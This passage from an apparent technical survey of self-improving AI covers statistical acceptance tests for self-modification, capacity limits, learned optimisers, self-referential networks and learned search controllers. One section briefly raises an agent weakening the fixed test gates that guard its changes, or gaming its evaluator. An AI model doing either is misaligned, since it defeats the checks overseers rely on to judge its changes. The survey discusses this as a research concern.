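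In a simulation with noisier results, some candidate changes were useful, some were harmful and some had no effect. With the total budget, 0.15% to 0.2% of runs accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when each test had a fixed 5% budget. Almost all the errors avoided were changes with no effect, which do little damage. Runs with the total budget also accepted fewer useful changes. When the largest possible gain was small, they accepted 0.32 useful changes per run instead of 1.30, and the final gain was about a quarter as large.

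Wu and colleagues calculated how often a candidate with that small gain would pass confirmation. It passes 29% of the time at a fixed 5% level, but less than 5% of the time in the tenth test under the budget. Their choice of test partly explains the low rate, but no test limited to the same 512 observations could pass the candidate more than about 15% of the time at the tenth test's level. They also prove that if the number of these observations per test has a fixed upper limit, the system will almost surely accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs for ever and good candidates keep coming. Larger tests can avoid this, but they require more resources.

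The only training run that followed the whole procedure had two tests. The candidates were copies of a network already trained to sort photographs into 100 categories, trained further at different learning rates. The first winner gained 11.9 points in 25,000 comparisons on the confirmation images, and the system installed it. The next winner, trained from the new version, scored 0.4 points better on development data but was level on the confirmation images, so the system kept the version it had. Both decisions were easy, and a fixed 5% test would have made them too. The run shows that the procedure works on a real network, but two tests are too few to estimate how often it makes mistakes. The group's longer training runs from earlier work now count only as exploratory, and for some of the changes marked as accepted, the plotted error bounds don't support acceptance.

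### How far the agent can change what it learns from

A confirmation test examines one candidate at a time. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study what happens to learning when an agent can keep enlarging the family of models it chooses from.

One example is a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree *d* can match any labels on *d* + 1 points, so with 60 training examples, a learner that raises the degree to 59 can fit them perfectly even if the labels are random. A perfect fit at that degree is no evidence that the learner will classify the next point correctly. Raising the degree never makes the best possible fit worse, so a learner that judges changes only by their fit to the training examples has no reason to stop raising it.

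The standard measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points on which a family of models can produce every possible labelling. Here it is *d* + 1. Wang and colleagues combine every family of models that the agent could reach by its own rule for accepting changes. They prove that this combined family is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" means that for any margin of error and any level of confidence, some number of examples is enough to achieve both, whatever the source of the data.

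The theorem has several assumptions:

- The examples are independent draws from one source that never changes, and the training data are independent of the validation data.
- The loss on each example lies between fixed limits.
- The agent changes one aspect of itself at a time, unless the combined family covers all the changes together.
- The theorem counts examples and ignores computing time.

Once the combined family is defined, the result follows from the classical theorem about fixed families. The new part is measuring the VC dimension of the combined family. Limiting each family separately isn't enough, because an agent that can reach infinitely many families may be able to fit any labels even if each family contains only one model and so has a VC dimension of zero. Switching to a new training algorithm for the same family doesn't change the limit.

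Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it meets two conditions. The new model family must lie inside a reference family that the designer fixed in advance and whose VC dimension is at most *K*. The new model's validation error must also be lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is a bound on how far the validation error of any model in the reference family is likely to be from its true error, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. If the true error starts at 30%, the best model in the reference family has a true error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 changes.

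This test can reuse the same validation data any number of times because ε already covers every model in the reference family, but it requires a large margin. For *n* validation examples, ε is roughly √((*K* + log(1/δ))/*n*), up to a constant. If the constant is 1, *K* is 100 and δ is 5%, a new model has to win by more than 20 points with 10,000 examples. With a million examples, the required margin falls to about two points.

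In practice, the size of the limit on capacity matters more than the theorem's distinction between finite and infinite capacity. A computer with a fixed memory of *N* bits can store at most 2<sup>*N*</sup> different models, so the VC dimension of everything it can reach is at most *N*. An agent with a gigabyte of memory therefore always has finite capacity, as the theorem requires, but its limit of about eight billion is useless if it has only a few thousand examples. A useful limit requires a reliable estimate of how flexible an agent can become when it changes its code, tools and memory together, which Wang and colleagues regard as an open problem.

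An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well. The theorem concerns the worst possible source of data, and large neural networks often generalise well where worst-case bounds would lead us to expect failure, as Wang and colleagues accept. Their proof that an agent will enlarge its family without end assumes that its utility function rewards capacity for its own sake. Without that reward, an agent may still do so if nothing limits it, but the proof doesn't show that it must.

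### A reliable answer about the wrong quantity

Both guarantees depend on a part of the system that the agent can't weaken. Wang and colleagues require that the two gates stay fixed or that every change to them preserve the same limit, and they don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the gates themselves. Even a perfectly protected test shows only whether a change improves the score the designer specified.

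The route planner from the first section could measure its routes by distance when its owner wants the parcels to arrive on time. A heuristic that sends vans through the city centre at rush hour would then shorten the routes but delay the parcels. It would pass every confirmation test because the measured improvement is real, and testing more routes would only make acceptance more certain. Wu and colleagues note that an error budget can't correct a misspecified objective. The problem can arise even if the agent doesn't try to game its evaluator, and gaming makes it worse.

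A change can also improve the average result while causing rare disasters. One that shortens every route by 1% but loses all of a day's parcels once in ten years would probably pass, since a few thousand test routes are unlikely to include such a day. The guarantees apply only to the kind of tasks in the test. If the company starts delivering in another city, earlier tests provide little evidence about whether the accepted changes help there, so the planner has to collect more.

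## Learned optimisers: training the rule that does the training

Training a neural network is a search for parameter values, often millions of them, that give a low loss (small errors on the training examples). Nearly all developers run this search with an update rule that a person wrote. A learned optimiser replaces that rule with a small neural network, whose own parameters are learned across many training tasks. This learning can involve a hundred thousand small adjustments, all made without the confirmation tests of a Statistical Gödel Machine.

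### From gradient descent to a learned rule

The standard hand-written rule is gradient descent. If θ<sub>*t*</sub> stands for the network's parameters after *t* steps and *L* for the loss, the next parameters are

θ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = θ<sub>*t*</sub> − α∇*L*(θ<sub>*t*</sub>)

The gradient ∇*L* gives how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If a parameter has a gradient of 2 and α is 0.01, the rule lowers that parameter by 0.02. Adam, a popular refinement, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to adjust the step. People designed Adam's formula by hand, and its users usually have to try several learning rates on each new task.

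A learned optimiser uses a more flexible rule:

θ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = θ<sub>*t*</sub> + *g*<sub>φ</sub>(∇*L*(θ<sub>*t*</sub>), *m<sub>t</sub>*)

Here *g*<sub>φ</sub> is a network with parameters φ, and *m<sub>t</sub>* is a memory of earlier steps, such as Adam's running averages. Gradient descent is the special case in which *g*<sub>φ</sub> multiplies the gradient by −α. Many learned optimisers apply the same tiny network separately to each parameter in θ, so φ can stay small even if θ contains a billion numbers. Designers build a learned optimiser to search, unlike a mesa-optimiser, which is a trained model that came to search during training.

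Two nested loops train φ:

1. The outer loop picks a task, which consists of a dataset, a network to train on it, and random starting values for θ.
2. The inner loop trains that network for *T* steps with the current *g*<sub>φ</sub> and records the losses.
3. The outer loop adjusts φ in a direction that should make those losses lower.
4. The process starts again with another task.

Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Celo*, write the goal of the outer loop as

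φ\* = arg min<sub>φ</sub> E<sub>tasks</sub>[ (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *L*(θ<sub>*t*</sub>) ]

The outer loop searches for the optimiser parameters φ that give the lowest loss, averaged over a whole training run and across tasks. Once the outer loop ends, φ stays fixed and anyone can use the optimiser on a new task. This process improves how the optimiser searches, but does not change the rule that trained it.

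### Why the outer loop is unstable

The obvious way to adjust φ is to calculate how the loss depends on it and apply gradient descent again. But φ affects the first step, which affects the second, and so on to the end of the run. The formula in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) therefore contains a product with one factor per step:

d*L<sub>T</sub>*/dφ = ∂*L<sub>T</sub>*/∂φ + Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (∂*L<sub>T</sub>*/∂θ<sub>*T*</sub>) · (Π<sub>*i*=*k*+1…*T*</sub> ∂θ<sub>*i*</sub>/∂θ<sub>*i*−1</sub>) · (∂θ<sub>*k*</sub>/∂φ)

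Each factor ∂θ<sub>*i*</sub>/∂θ<sub>*i*−1</sub> describes how a small change in the parameters carries over to the next step. Over 2,000 steps, factors that each enlarge the change by 1% multiply it by about 440 million, while factors that each shrink it by 1% leave about two billionths of it. The outer gradient explodes in the first case and vanishes in the second, and either way it is little use for training φ.

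Researchers often avoid this product by using evolution strategies. They pick a small random change ε and run the inner loop twice, once with φ + ε and once with φ − ε, then move φ in the direction that gave the lower loss. Averaging over many random changes estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss. This avoids the extreme sensitivity to φ, but each estimate takes many inner runs.

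Adjusting φ every 50 inner steps takes less computation than waiting for the end of the run. But if each adjustment counts only the loss within those 50 steps, it biases φ towards updates that lower the loss quickly but make later progress harder. Persistent evolution strategies (PES) corrects this bias by adding up all the random changes to φ since the inner run began. It uses the whole sum when it evaluates a later loss, so each adjustment accounts for the effects of early changes on later losses.

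PES still provides no information about steps beyond the longest run in training. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) drew the length of each run from a distribution between 100 and 2,000 steps that favours short runs, so half of the runs end before step 450 and fewer than a quarter get past step 1,000. Small errors also add up over a run, so the optimiser is most likely to fail in the late steps, where it has had the least training.

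The outer objective can also reward the wrong result. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), an optimiser trained to reduce training loss did so faster than existing methods, but the networks it trained performed poorly on test examples. A second optimiser, trained to reduce validation loss instead, beat existing methods on test loss.

### From early experiments to VeLO

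Samy Bengio and colleagues trained simple update rules for small networks in 1992. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell used gradient descent to train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to learn new tasks. The network's weights stayed fixed during a new task, and it stored everything it learned in its memory. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues revived the idea in 2016 with *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*. Their recurrent network took the gradient of one parameter at a time and returned an update for it. It outperformed hand-designed optimisers on problems similar to those it was trained on, but it failed when the network it was optimising used a different activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input.

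Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google (*VeLO*, 2022) then trained an optimiser on a far larger scale, using between 1,000 and 4,000 accelerators for about four weeks, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. The training tasks included image classifiers, language models and other learned optimisers. VeLO has two levels. For each block of parameters, a recurrent network takes as input the loss, summary statistics and the fraction of training completed, and outputs the weights of a tiny network with four units in each hidden layer. This tiny network updates the individual parameters.

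VeLO needs no tuning, but the user must specify the total number of training steps in advance. Metz and colleagues found that it trained models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks, and more than four times faster on about half of them. On over 85% of the tasks, one VeLO run beat the best of 1,000 runs with different settings of NAdamW, a more elaborate relative of Adam. The tasks were small, with training runs of under an hour on one chip, and resembled the tasks VeLO was trained on.

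VeLO performed worse on less familiar tasks. It did worse than tuned optimisers on models with more than about 500 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimiser, even though it used four times as many examples per step. It also became unreliable when runs approached 200,000 steps, the length of the longest runs in its training. In a reinforcement learning task with a simulated four-legged robot, one training setup with VeLO resulted in the robot standing still.

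Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO independently on four larger tasks from MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, with the competing optimisers at their default settings. Within the time limit, Adam reached the target for training loss or accuracy on all four tasks, while VeLO reached it on one. On validation data, VeLO reached the target on three tasks and Adam on one. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO benefited from fitting the training data less closely, since several tasks were prone to overfitting.

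VeLO's performance also depended on the number of steps the user entered. When this number was set to 75% of the steps that fitted in the time limit, VeLO reached the training target on one task where it had failed with the full number, but missed it on another where it had succeeded. Users may therefore have to tune this number much as they would a learning rate.

Training VeLO took so much compute that even a large advantage would be slow to make up for it. If VeLO halved the compute needed for every later training run, developers would have to use it for work that would otherwise take 8,000 TPU-months before they saved as much compute as its own training used. That is possible for an optimiser that many people share, but VeLO did worst on the largest training runs, where developers could save the most.

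### Cheaper learned optimisers

Since 2025, researchers have trained much smaller optimisers that compete with hand-designed ones on some large tasks. Moudgil's group developed Celo and Celo2. ELO is a training method from *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), and its designers also applied it to Celo2. All three used the same four training tasks, in which a network with one hidden layer of 32 units classifies 8 × 8-pixel images.

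| Optimiser | Outer-loop training | Main result against hand-designed optimisers |
|---|---|---|
| VeLO (2022) | About 4,000 TPU-months | Faster than learning-rate-tuned Adam on 83 small tasks, but behind tuned optimisers on large models |
| Celo (2025) | 24 GPU-hours | Better overall than 15 tuned optimisers on 17 unseen tasks |
| Celo2 (2026) | 4.5 GPU-hours | Better than tuned AdamW on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters |
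| Celo2 trained with ELO (2026) | Under 7 GPU-hours | Better than tuned AdamW on all tasks, but behind Muon on the same size of language model |

AdamW is a variant of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Muon, a more recent hand-designed optimiser, adjusts the update to each weight matrix to keep a few directions from dominating, a step called orthogonalisation.

Celo splits the optimiser into an update rule and a scheduler that sets the overall step size. The outer loop trains the rule first, freezes it and then trains the scheduler. Moudgil and colleagues divided Adam's best final loss by Celo's on each of the 17 test tasks and averaged the middle half of the results. A score above 1 means Celo did better than Adam. Celo scored 1.20, while the same design scored 0.89 when both parts were trained together and 0.99 without a scheduler.

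They also multiplied the parameters of the practice networks by random factors between 0.001 and 1,000, and adjusted the starting values to compensate. Each network still computed the same function at the start, but its gradients had a different scale, so four tasks could substitute for many. Without this step, the score fell to 1.07. All the test runs lasted 2,000 steps, as long as the longest practice runs, so the result provides no evidence about longer training.

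Celo's scheduler did not transfer well to large models. Celo2 leaves it out, and the user again has to choose a learning rate. The learned part only determines the direction of the update, and a fixed formula then orthogonalises the update and sets its size. In one test, Moudgil and colleagues trained an image classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as the longest practice run. Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps.

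Much of Celo2's strength seems to come from its hand-designed parts. On a language model with 124 million parameters, one variant of Celo2 finished with a loss of 3.35588, compared with 3.35636 for Muon. The only difference between them was that the Celo2 variant orthogonalised a learned update, while Muon orthogonalised a running average of gradients, so the learned network improved the loss by about 0.0005. The default version of Celo2 did slightly worse than Muon, at 3.36785. Celo2 also needs more memory than Adam, and orthogonalisation makes its runs take about 1.3 times as long.

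ELO addresses the shortage of practice at late steps. With a probability of 80%, an inner run starts from a saved state instead of random parameters. The saved state is the point of lowest loss in an earlier run, after which training stalled or diverged. On its own, this made the outer loop unstable, because the untrained optimiser had to handle difficult situations from the start. Huang and colleagues therefore combined it with an expert, which is an existing hand-designed optimiser:

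θ<sub>*n*+1</sub> = (1 − *a*)·θ<sup>expert</sup><sub>*n*+1</sub> + *a*·θ<sup>learned</sup><sub>*n*+1</sub>

At first *a* is 0, so the expert makes all the updates and the learned optimiser only imitates them. As *a* rises to 1, the learned optimiser takes over, and the outer objective changes from imitation to reducing the loss. Muon was the best expert for Celo2, and Adam was the best for a simpler design.

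On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a vision transformer trained with this version of Celo2 classified 76.4% of validation images correctly, compared with 75.9% for the original Celo2 and 74.0% for AdamW. A ResNet-50, an older type of network, reached 76.1% with this version and 75.8% with each of the other two. These comparisons did not include Muon. On language models, the ELO version beat Muon at 30 million and 124 million parameters, but not at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

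*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports an even greater extrapolation in length. Its optimiser practised on runs of only 160 steps and still worked on unfamiliar language tasks over 100,000 steps, 625 times as long. Short practice runs therefore don't always prevent an optimiser from working on long ones. The paper compares the optimiser with Adam and with gradient descent, with and without momentum, but not with Muon.

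The outer-loop figures in the table also don't include all the compute these optimisers need. Training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 13 billion tokens, as in the Celo2 test, takes about 10<sup>20</sup> arithmetic operations, or 70 hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> a second. Tuning the learning rate by trying seven values would take about 490 hours, over a hundred times as long as training Celo2. AdamW needs the same tuning, but VeLO was meant to make it unnecessary.

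The stated compute figures also leave out the experiments that people ran by hand, outside the outer loop, to arrive at each design. Moudgil and colleagues compared versions of Celo2 by the validation loss of a 30-million-parameter language model, and Huang and colleagues chose the 80% probability partly by its effect on the 124-million-parameter model. Both models are also among the main tests, so those results are probably a little better than results on entirely new tasks would be.

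### Learning a rule for reinforcement learning

All the optimisers above aim to reduce a loss that someone has already written. In reinforcement learning, the update rule also has to turn the agent's experience into a training signal. Standard methods train an agent to predict its future reward, then make actions more likely if they turn out better than predicted. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) examined whether a system could learn both what to predict and how to use the predictions.

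Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiscoRL, a later and much larger system, in *Nature* in 2025. Its agent outputs action probabilities and a set of predictions with no predefined meaning. A meta-network takes these outputs and the rewards and produces a target for each output. The agent then moves its outputs towards the targets. The outer loop trains the meta-network on the experience of many agents in many environments, so that agents which follow its targets earn more reward.

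The best-known version, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari video games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it scored 13.86 on these games, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. The score is the average of the middle half of the game scores, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Fresh agents learned the games from scratch, but the rule had already been trained on them, so the Atari score alone is weak evidence of how general the rule is.

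Better evidence comes from its transfer to ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three groups of games it had not trained on. Another version, Disco103, trained on a more varied set of environments and did better still. This is consistent with the results from VeLO and Celo, where training on a wide range of tasks helped the optimiser on new ones.

According to *disco rl*, the project's web page (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), the predictions identified upcoming large rewards and how random the agent's future choices would be, although nobody had told the system to predict either. But the researchers did choose the environments, the form of the targets and the reward that the outer loop maximises. A DiscoRL agent also cannot revise the finished rule it uses.

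### Optimisers that train optimisers

Since φ is itself a set of network parameters, a learned optimiser can in principle train another learned optimiser or continue its own training. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) describes an early attempt, in which a trained learned optimiser trained new ones from scratch. The paper compares this to a self-hosting compiler, which translates its own source code into a form the computer can run. A hand-designed optimiser was still needed to train the first learned one, and Metz and colleagues later judged the optimisers from such experiments too unreliable to take over the outer loop completely.

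Metz (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed the hand-designed optimiser altogether. The system starts with a population of learned optimisers whose parameters are random, and works in three layers:

1. Learned optimisers train models on ordinary tasks.
2. Learned optimisers from the same population also update the parameters of the optimisers in the first layer.
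3. Population-based training compares the results, copies the more successful members and varies them.

Progress is slow at first because random optimisers make poor updates. As they get better at training models, they also get better at training one another, and Metz reports a positive feedback loop in which they improved rapidly. Only the first two layers are self-referential. The population-based training in the third layer stays fixed, as do the tasks and the loss. Without selection by population-based training, nothing would favour the random optimisers whose first updates happened to help.

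The feedback speeds up the outer loop but doesn't change its objective. If a perfect outer optimiser and a slow one both find the φ with the lowest average loss, they produce the same learned optimiser. In practice, a better outer optimiser may find a better φ in the time available. To credit any such gain to self-reference, researchers would need to compare the result with that of a hand-designed outer optimiser that uses the same total computation.

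Metz and colleagues ran the hardest test of this idea with VeLO. They first used it to train small learned optimisers for single tasks. With gradients from evolution strategies, VeLO matched or beat Adam with a tuned learning rate in two of three cases and diverged in the third. On a small mixture of image tasks, it matched tuned Adam when training a simple optimiser but diverged when training one with VeLO's own structure. Using four times as many tasks per outer step made it more stable, but it still did worse than Adam.

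Finally, Metz and colleagues used about 4,000 machines to repeat VeLO's own training with VeLO as the outer optimiser. The loss fell at first, but training diverged after about 500 steps. VeLO made steady progress when training an older type of learned optimiser at the same scale, and after three days that optimiser matched tuned Adam on more than half of the test tasks. Metz and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimisers were "currently out of reach". They attributed the failure to training an optimiser being very different from the tasks VeLO was trained on, such as training an image classifier.

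Later optimisers are more stable, so the outcome might be different now, but ELO still uses AdamW in its outer loop. ELO takes only a few GPU-hours to train, so a faster outer optimiser would save little compute. The short training time would, however, let researchers test self-training with much less compute than they would need with VeLO.

### Weight matrices that generate their own updates

A learned optimiser and the model it trains are normally separate networks. Kazuki Irie, Imanol Schlag and colleagues combined them in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022), which builds on work by Schmidhuber in the early 1990s. Their network has a matrix *W* that produces both its answers and the changes to itself. At step *t*, it receives an input *x<sub>t</sub>* and calculates

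(*y<sub>t</sub>*, *k<sub>t</sub>*, *q<sub>t</sub>*, β<sub>*t*</sub>) = *W*<sub>*t*−1</sub> *s*(*x<sub>t</sub>*)

*W<sub>t</sub>* = *W*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + σ(β<sub>*t*</sub>) · [*W*<sub>*t*−1</sub> *s*(*q<sub>t</sub>*) − *W*<sub>*t*−1</sub> *s*(*k<sub>t</sub>*)] *s*(*k<sub>t</sub>*)<sup>T</sup>

The output *y<sub>t</sub>* is the answer. The key *k<sub>t</sub>* selects which part of the matrix to change, the query *q<sub>t</sub>* selects what to change it towards, and σ(β<sub>*t*</sub>), a number between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. The function *s* turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1.

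Suppose *s*(*k<sub>t</sub>*) puts all its weight on the third position and *s*(*q<sub>t</sub>*) on the seventh. Multiplying *W* by each vector in turn gives its third and seventh columns. If the learning rate is 0.5, the update moves the third column halfway towards the seventh and leaves the other columns alone. The changed column also helps to produce the next key, query and learning rate, so this update affects how the matrix changes later.

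A network cannot easily output a separate change for each of its own weights. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, and an ordinary layer with a million outputs would need far more weights than that. The formula instead multiplies a column of 1,000 numbers by a row of 1,000 numbers, which gives a million changes. As a result, the matrix can make only changes of this form in a single step.

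Irie and colleagues tested the design on learning to classify images from a few examples and on several procedurally generated games, and reported competitive results. The matrix can change all its own entries while it works on a task, but not the update formula, the function *s* or its own size. It also doesn't control the outer loop that trains it to modify itself. In that loop, ordinary gradient descent sets the starting matrix *W*<sub>0</sub>, using an objective that the researchers supply, such as correct classification.

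Louis Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried to remove that outer process in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022). Their network starts with random weights and modifies itself as it runs. A method called fitness monotonic execution gives more computing time to versions that have earned more reward, so useful self-modifications have more chances to lead to others. The network learned to solve classic control tasks and bandit problems, in which it must find the option that gives the most reward. These tasks are very small compared with training language models, as Celo2 does. Kirsch and Schmidhuber still chose the tasks, the reward and the rule that turns reward into computing time, and the network can't change any of these.

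## Controllers that learn where to search

A planner with a good model of the world still has to decide which possibilities to examine and when to stop. A search controller is a policy that makes these decisions. Programmers can write one by hand, but researchers have also trained networks as controllers and used language models to rewrite controller code. Good control depends on an accurate estimate of how much another step of search would help.

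### What a computation is worth

Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 5, or a risky one worth either 0 or 8 with equal probability. The risky action is worth 4 on average, so without more information the agent takes the safe one. If a computation first reveals what the risky action is worth, the agent can take it when it is worth 8 and take the safe action otherwise, for an average of 6.5. The computation raises the expected result by 1.5, so it is worth running if the penalty for running it is less than 1.5.

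In general, the value of a computation *c* is

VOC(*c*) = E[max<sub>*i*</sub> μ<sub>*i*</sub> after *c*] − max<sub>*i*</sub> μ<sub>*i*</sub> now − cost(*c*)

where μ<sub>*i*</sub> is the agent's estimate of what action *i* is worth. A computation is useful only if it might change the agent's choice. If the risky action were worth 0 or 4.9, the agent would take the safe one whatever it found out.

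The formula assumes that the agent acts straight after the computation. Russell and Wefald call this the single-step assumption in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) gives the full definition, in which the agent keeps computing as well as it can and stops when no computation has a positive value. This value is usually too hard to calculate because it depends on every possible later computation, so Russell and Wefald used the simpler formula to control an Othello program. Their program soundly beat one that used alpha–beta search with the same evaluation function, and examined significantly fewer positions.

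They also showed that the assumption fails when two computations are useful only together. Suppose the risky action is worth 8 if two independent conditions both hold and 0 otherwise. Each condition holds half of the time, and each check subtracts 0.2 from the payoff. If one condition turns out to hold, the risky action is worth 4 on average, which is still less than 5. A single check therefore never changes the choice, and the formula gives it a value of −0.2. But an agent that checks one condition, and then the other if the first holds, gets 8 a quarter of the time and 5 otherwise. This averages 5.75, or 5.45 after subtracting an average of 0.3 for the checks, which is 0.45 more than the agent would get without checking.

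In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove that the single-step rule never computes when an ideal controller would stop, though it can stop too early. According to *Learning to select computations*, the rule is optimal if each computation improves the decision by less than the one before.

Hay and colleagues also show that the best computation depends on which other actions are available. In one of their examples, action A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and action B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances, and finding out either action's value reduces the agent's utility by 0.2. If a third action, C, is worth 0, the agent should investigate A first, but if C is worth 1, it should investigate B first. A controller therefore can't always find the best computation by scoring each action separately and examining the one with the highest score.

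They also show that the average number of computations an ideal controller runs is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. In the opening example, perfect information is worth 1.5, so at a cost of 0.1 per computation the limit is 15. A particular run can last much longer if the results keep cancelling out.

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which examines possible futures one simulation at a time. Each simulation follows a series of moves from the current position to one that the search hasn't examined yet, evaluates it, and updates the average score of every move on the way. A common version, UCT, chooses the move *a* in position *s* with the highest value of

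*Q*(*s*,*a*) + *c*·√(log *N*(*s*)/*N*(*s*,*a*))

where *Q* is the move's average score, *N*(*s*) counts visits to the position and *N*(*s*,*a*) counts how often the search has tried the move. A larger *c* favours moves that the search has rarely tried.

UCT comes from research on bandit problems, where every trial brings a real gain or loss. Hay and colleagues point out that simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so UCT avoids poor-looking moves too much. It also has no way to decide when to stop. Their own rules, based on the value of computation, did better in simple one-off decisions and in Go.

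AlphaZero's version also uses its network's move probabilities, and the network learns from the moves that the search selects most often. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), which tested the idea on the board game Hex, calls such a loop expert iteration, with the tree search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. The loop works because looking ahead usually produces better moves than the network does alone.

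For example, suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds that it wins a piece four moves later and raises the probability to 60%. Training moves the network's probability for such a sacrifice towards 60% in similar positions. The next search examines the sacrifice straight away and can use more of its simulations on the moves that follow.

DeepMind (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero started from completely random play and later won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. The training loop can continue only as long as the search finds better moves than the network does alone. The rule that selects simulations stays as the programmers wrote it and doesn't estimate whether more search is worthwhile. In AlphaZero's chess match against Stockfish, Silver and colleagues gave both programs a minute for every move, including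 obvious ones.

### Networks that run the search

Pascanu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning model-based planning from scratch*, trained an agent to decide when to plan. At each step, a network called the manager chooses whether to act or to imagine. When it chooses to imagine, another network proposes an action, a learned model predicts the result, and a memory stores it for later decisions. In the main test, the agent could fire a simulated spaceship's thrusters at most three times to steer it to its mothership, past five planets whose gravity bent its path.

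The group trained the manager to reduce the sum of the steering error and penalties for fuel use and each imagined action. The manager therefore had to learn the trade-off described by the value of computation without being given the formula. Agents that could imagine more actions steered better. As the penalty for imagining rose, they imagined less and steered worse, until they stopped imagining. Agents performed best when they could imagine an action from either the present situation or the latest imagined one, rather than from only one of these.

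*Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018) kept the outline of Monte Carlo tree search but replaced its formulas with neural networks. Each position in the tree has a list of 128 numbers instead of an average score and a visit count. Separate networks fill in the list for a new position, choose which move to simulate, update the lists on the way back up the tree and select the final move.

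The researchers tested MCTSnet on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box back, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. With 25 simulations per move, MCTSnet solved 84% of levels. An ordinary tree search with a learned evaluation solved about 30% with the same number of simulations, and needed 20 times as many to match MCTSnet. Adding learned move probabilities raised the ordinary search's success rate to about 65%.

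Guez and colleagues trained MCTSnet to imitate the moves of an ordinary tree search that used about 2,000 simulations per move and solved 92% of the levels. The network achieved most of that performance with a search 80 times shorter, but the experiment doesn't show that it could outperform the search it imitated.

Learning where to search was difficult because the final move depends on many simulations, and it is hard to tell which of them helped. Guez and colleagues credited each simulation with the amount by which it reduced the error of the final prediction, plus a share of later reductions. Counting later reductions in full would have been correct in theory, but giving them less weight worked better because they were noisy. Ignoring them would amount to the single-step assumption. MCTSnet also did reasonably well when it chose its simulations at random, so part of its advantage came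 from how it combined the results rather than from where it searched.

In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) trained the Thinker agent by reinforcement learning, together with a model of the game, without a teacher or a perfect simulator. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 steps in the model. At each step, it chooses a move to imagine and whether to return to the present position afterwards. Only real moves earn reward. After 50 million frames of Sokoban, Thinker solved 94.5% of levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without a model. It learned to abandon an imagined line of moves when it reached a position it could not undo.

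On 57 Atari games, Thinker's median score was 261% of a human player's, compared with 102% without the model. Thinker had no advantage in some games where a single action changes little. In Q\*bert, for example, the player makes a real decision only once every five or more actions, and Thinker looks at most five actions ahead.

These comparisons count frames of play, not computation. Thinker takes 20 steps for every real move and also has to train its model. Chung and colleagues found that nine imagined steps worked as well as 19 in Sokoban, but Thinker can't choose the number. MCTSnet's number of simulations doesn't depend on the position either, so only the spaceship agent learned when to stop. Sokoban doesn't require an explicit model, since a network without one had solved 93% of levels after the same number of frames as Thinker.

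### Solvers that language models rewrite

A search procedure can also remain ordinary code that a language model edits. Programs for Boolean satisfiability (SAT) are well suited to this because their answers are easy to check. The task in a SAT problem is to decide whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A typical solver sets a variable, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction, recording the cause to avoid repeating it. Heuristics determine which variable to set next, when to restart and which records to delete.

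In *SolSearch*, Sheng and Lin (2025) had a language model modify solver code by trial and error. In preliminary experiments, this improved the PAR-2 score of Z3, a widely used solver, by 11%. PAR-2, the usual score for solvers, is the average running time, with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, applied the idea to whole solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers in the 2024 SAT Competition and ran for 70 cycles:

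1. Agents built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, plan a change and edit the code.
2. The system compiles the new version and runs it on 115 simple formulas.
3. It runs the version on harder problems with known answers. If the solver reports that a formula is satisfiable, the system checks the values it found. If it reports that none exist, it must supply a proof, which a separate program checks.
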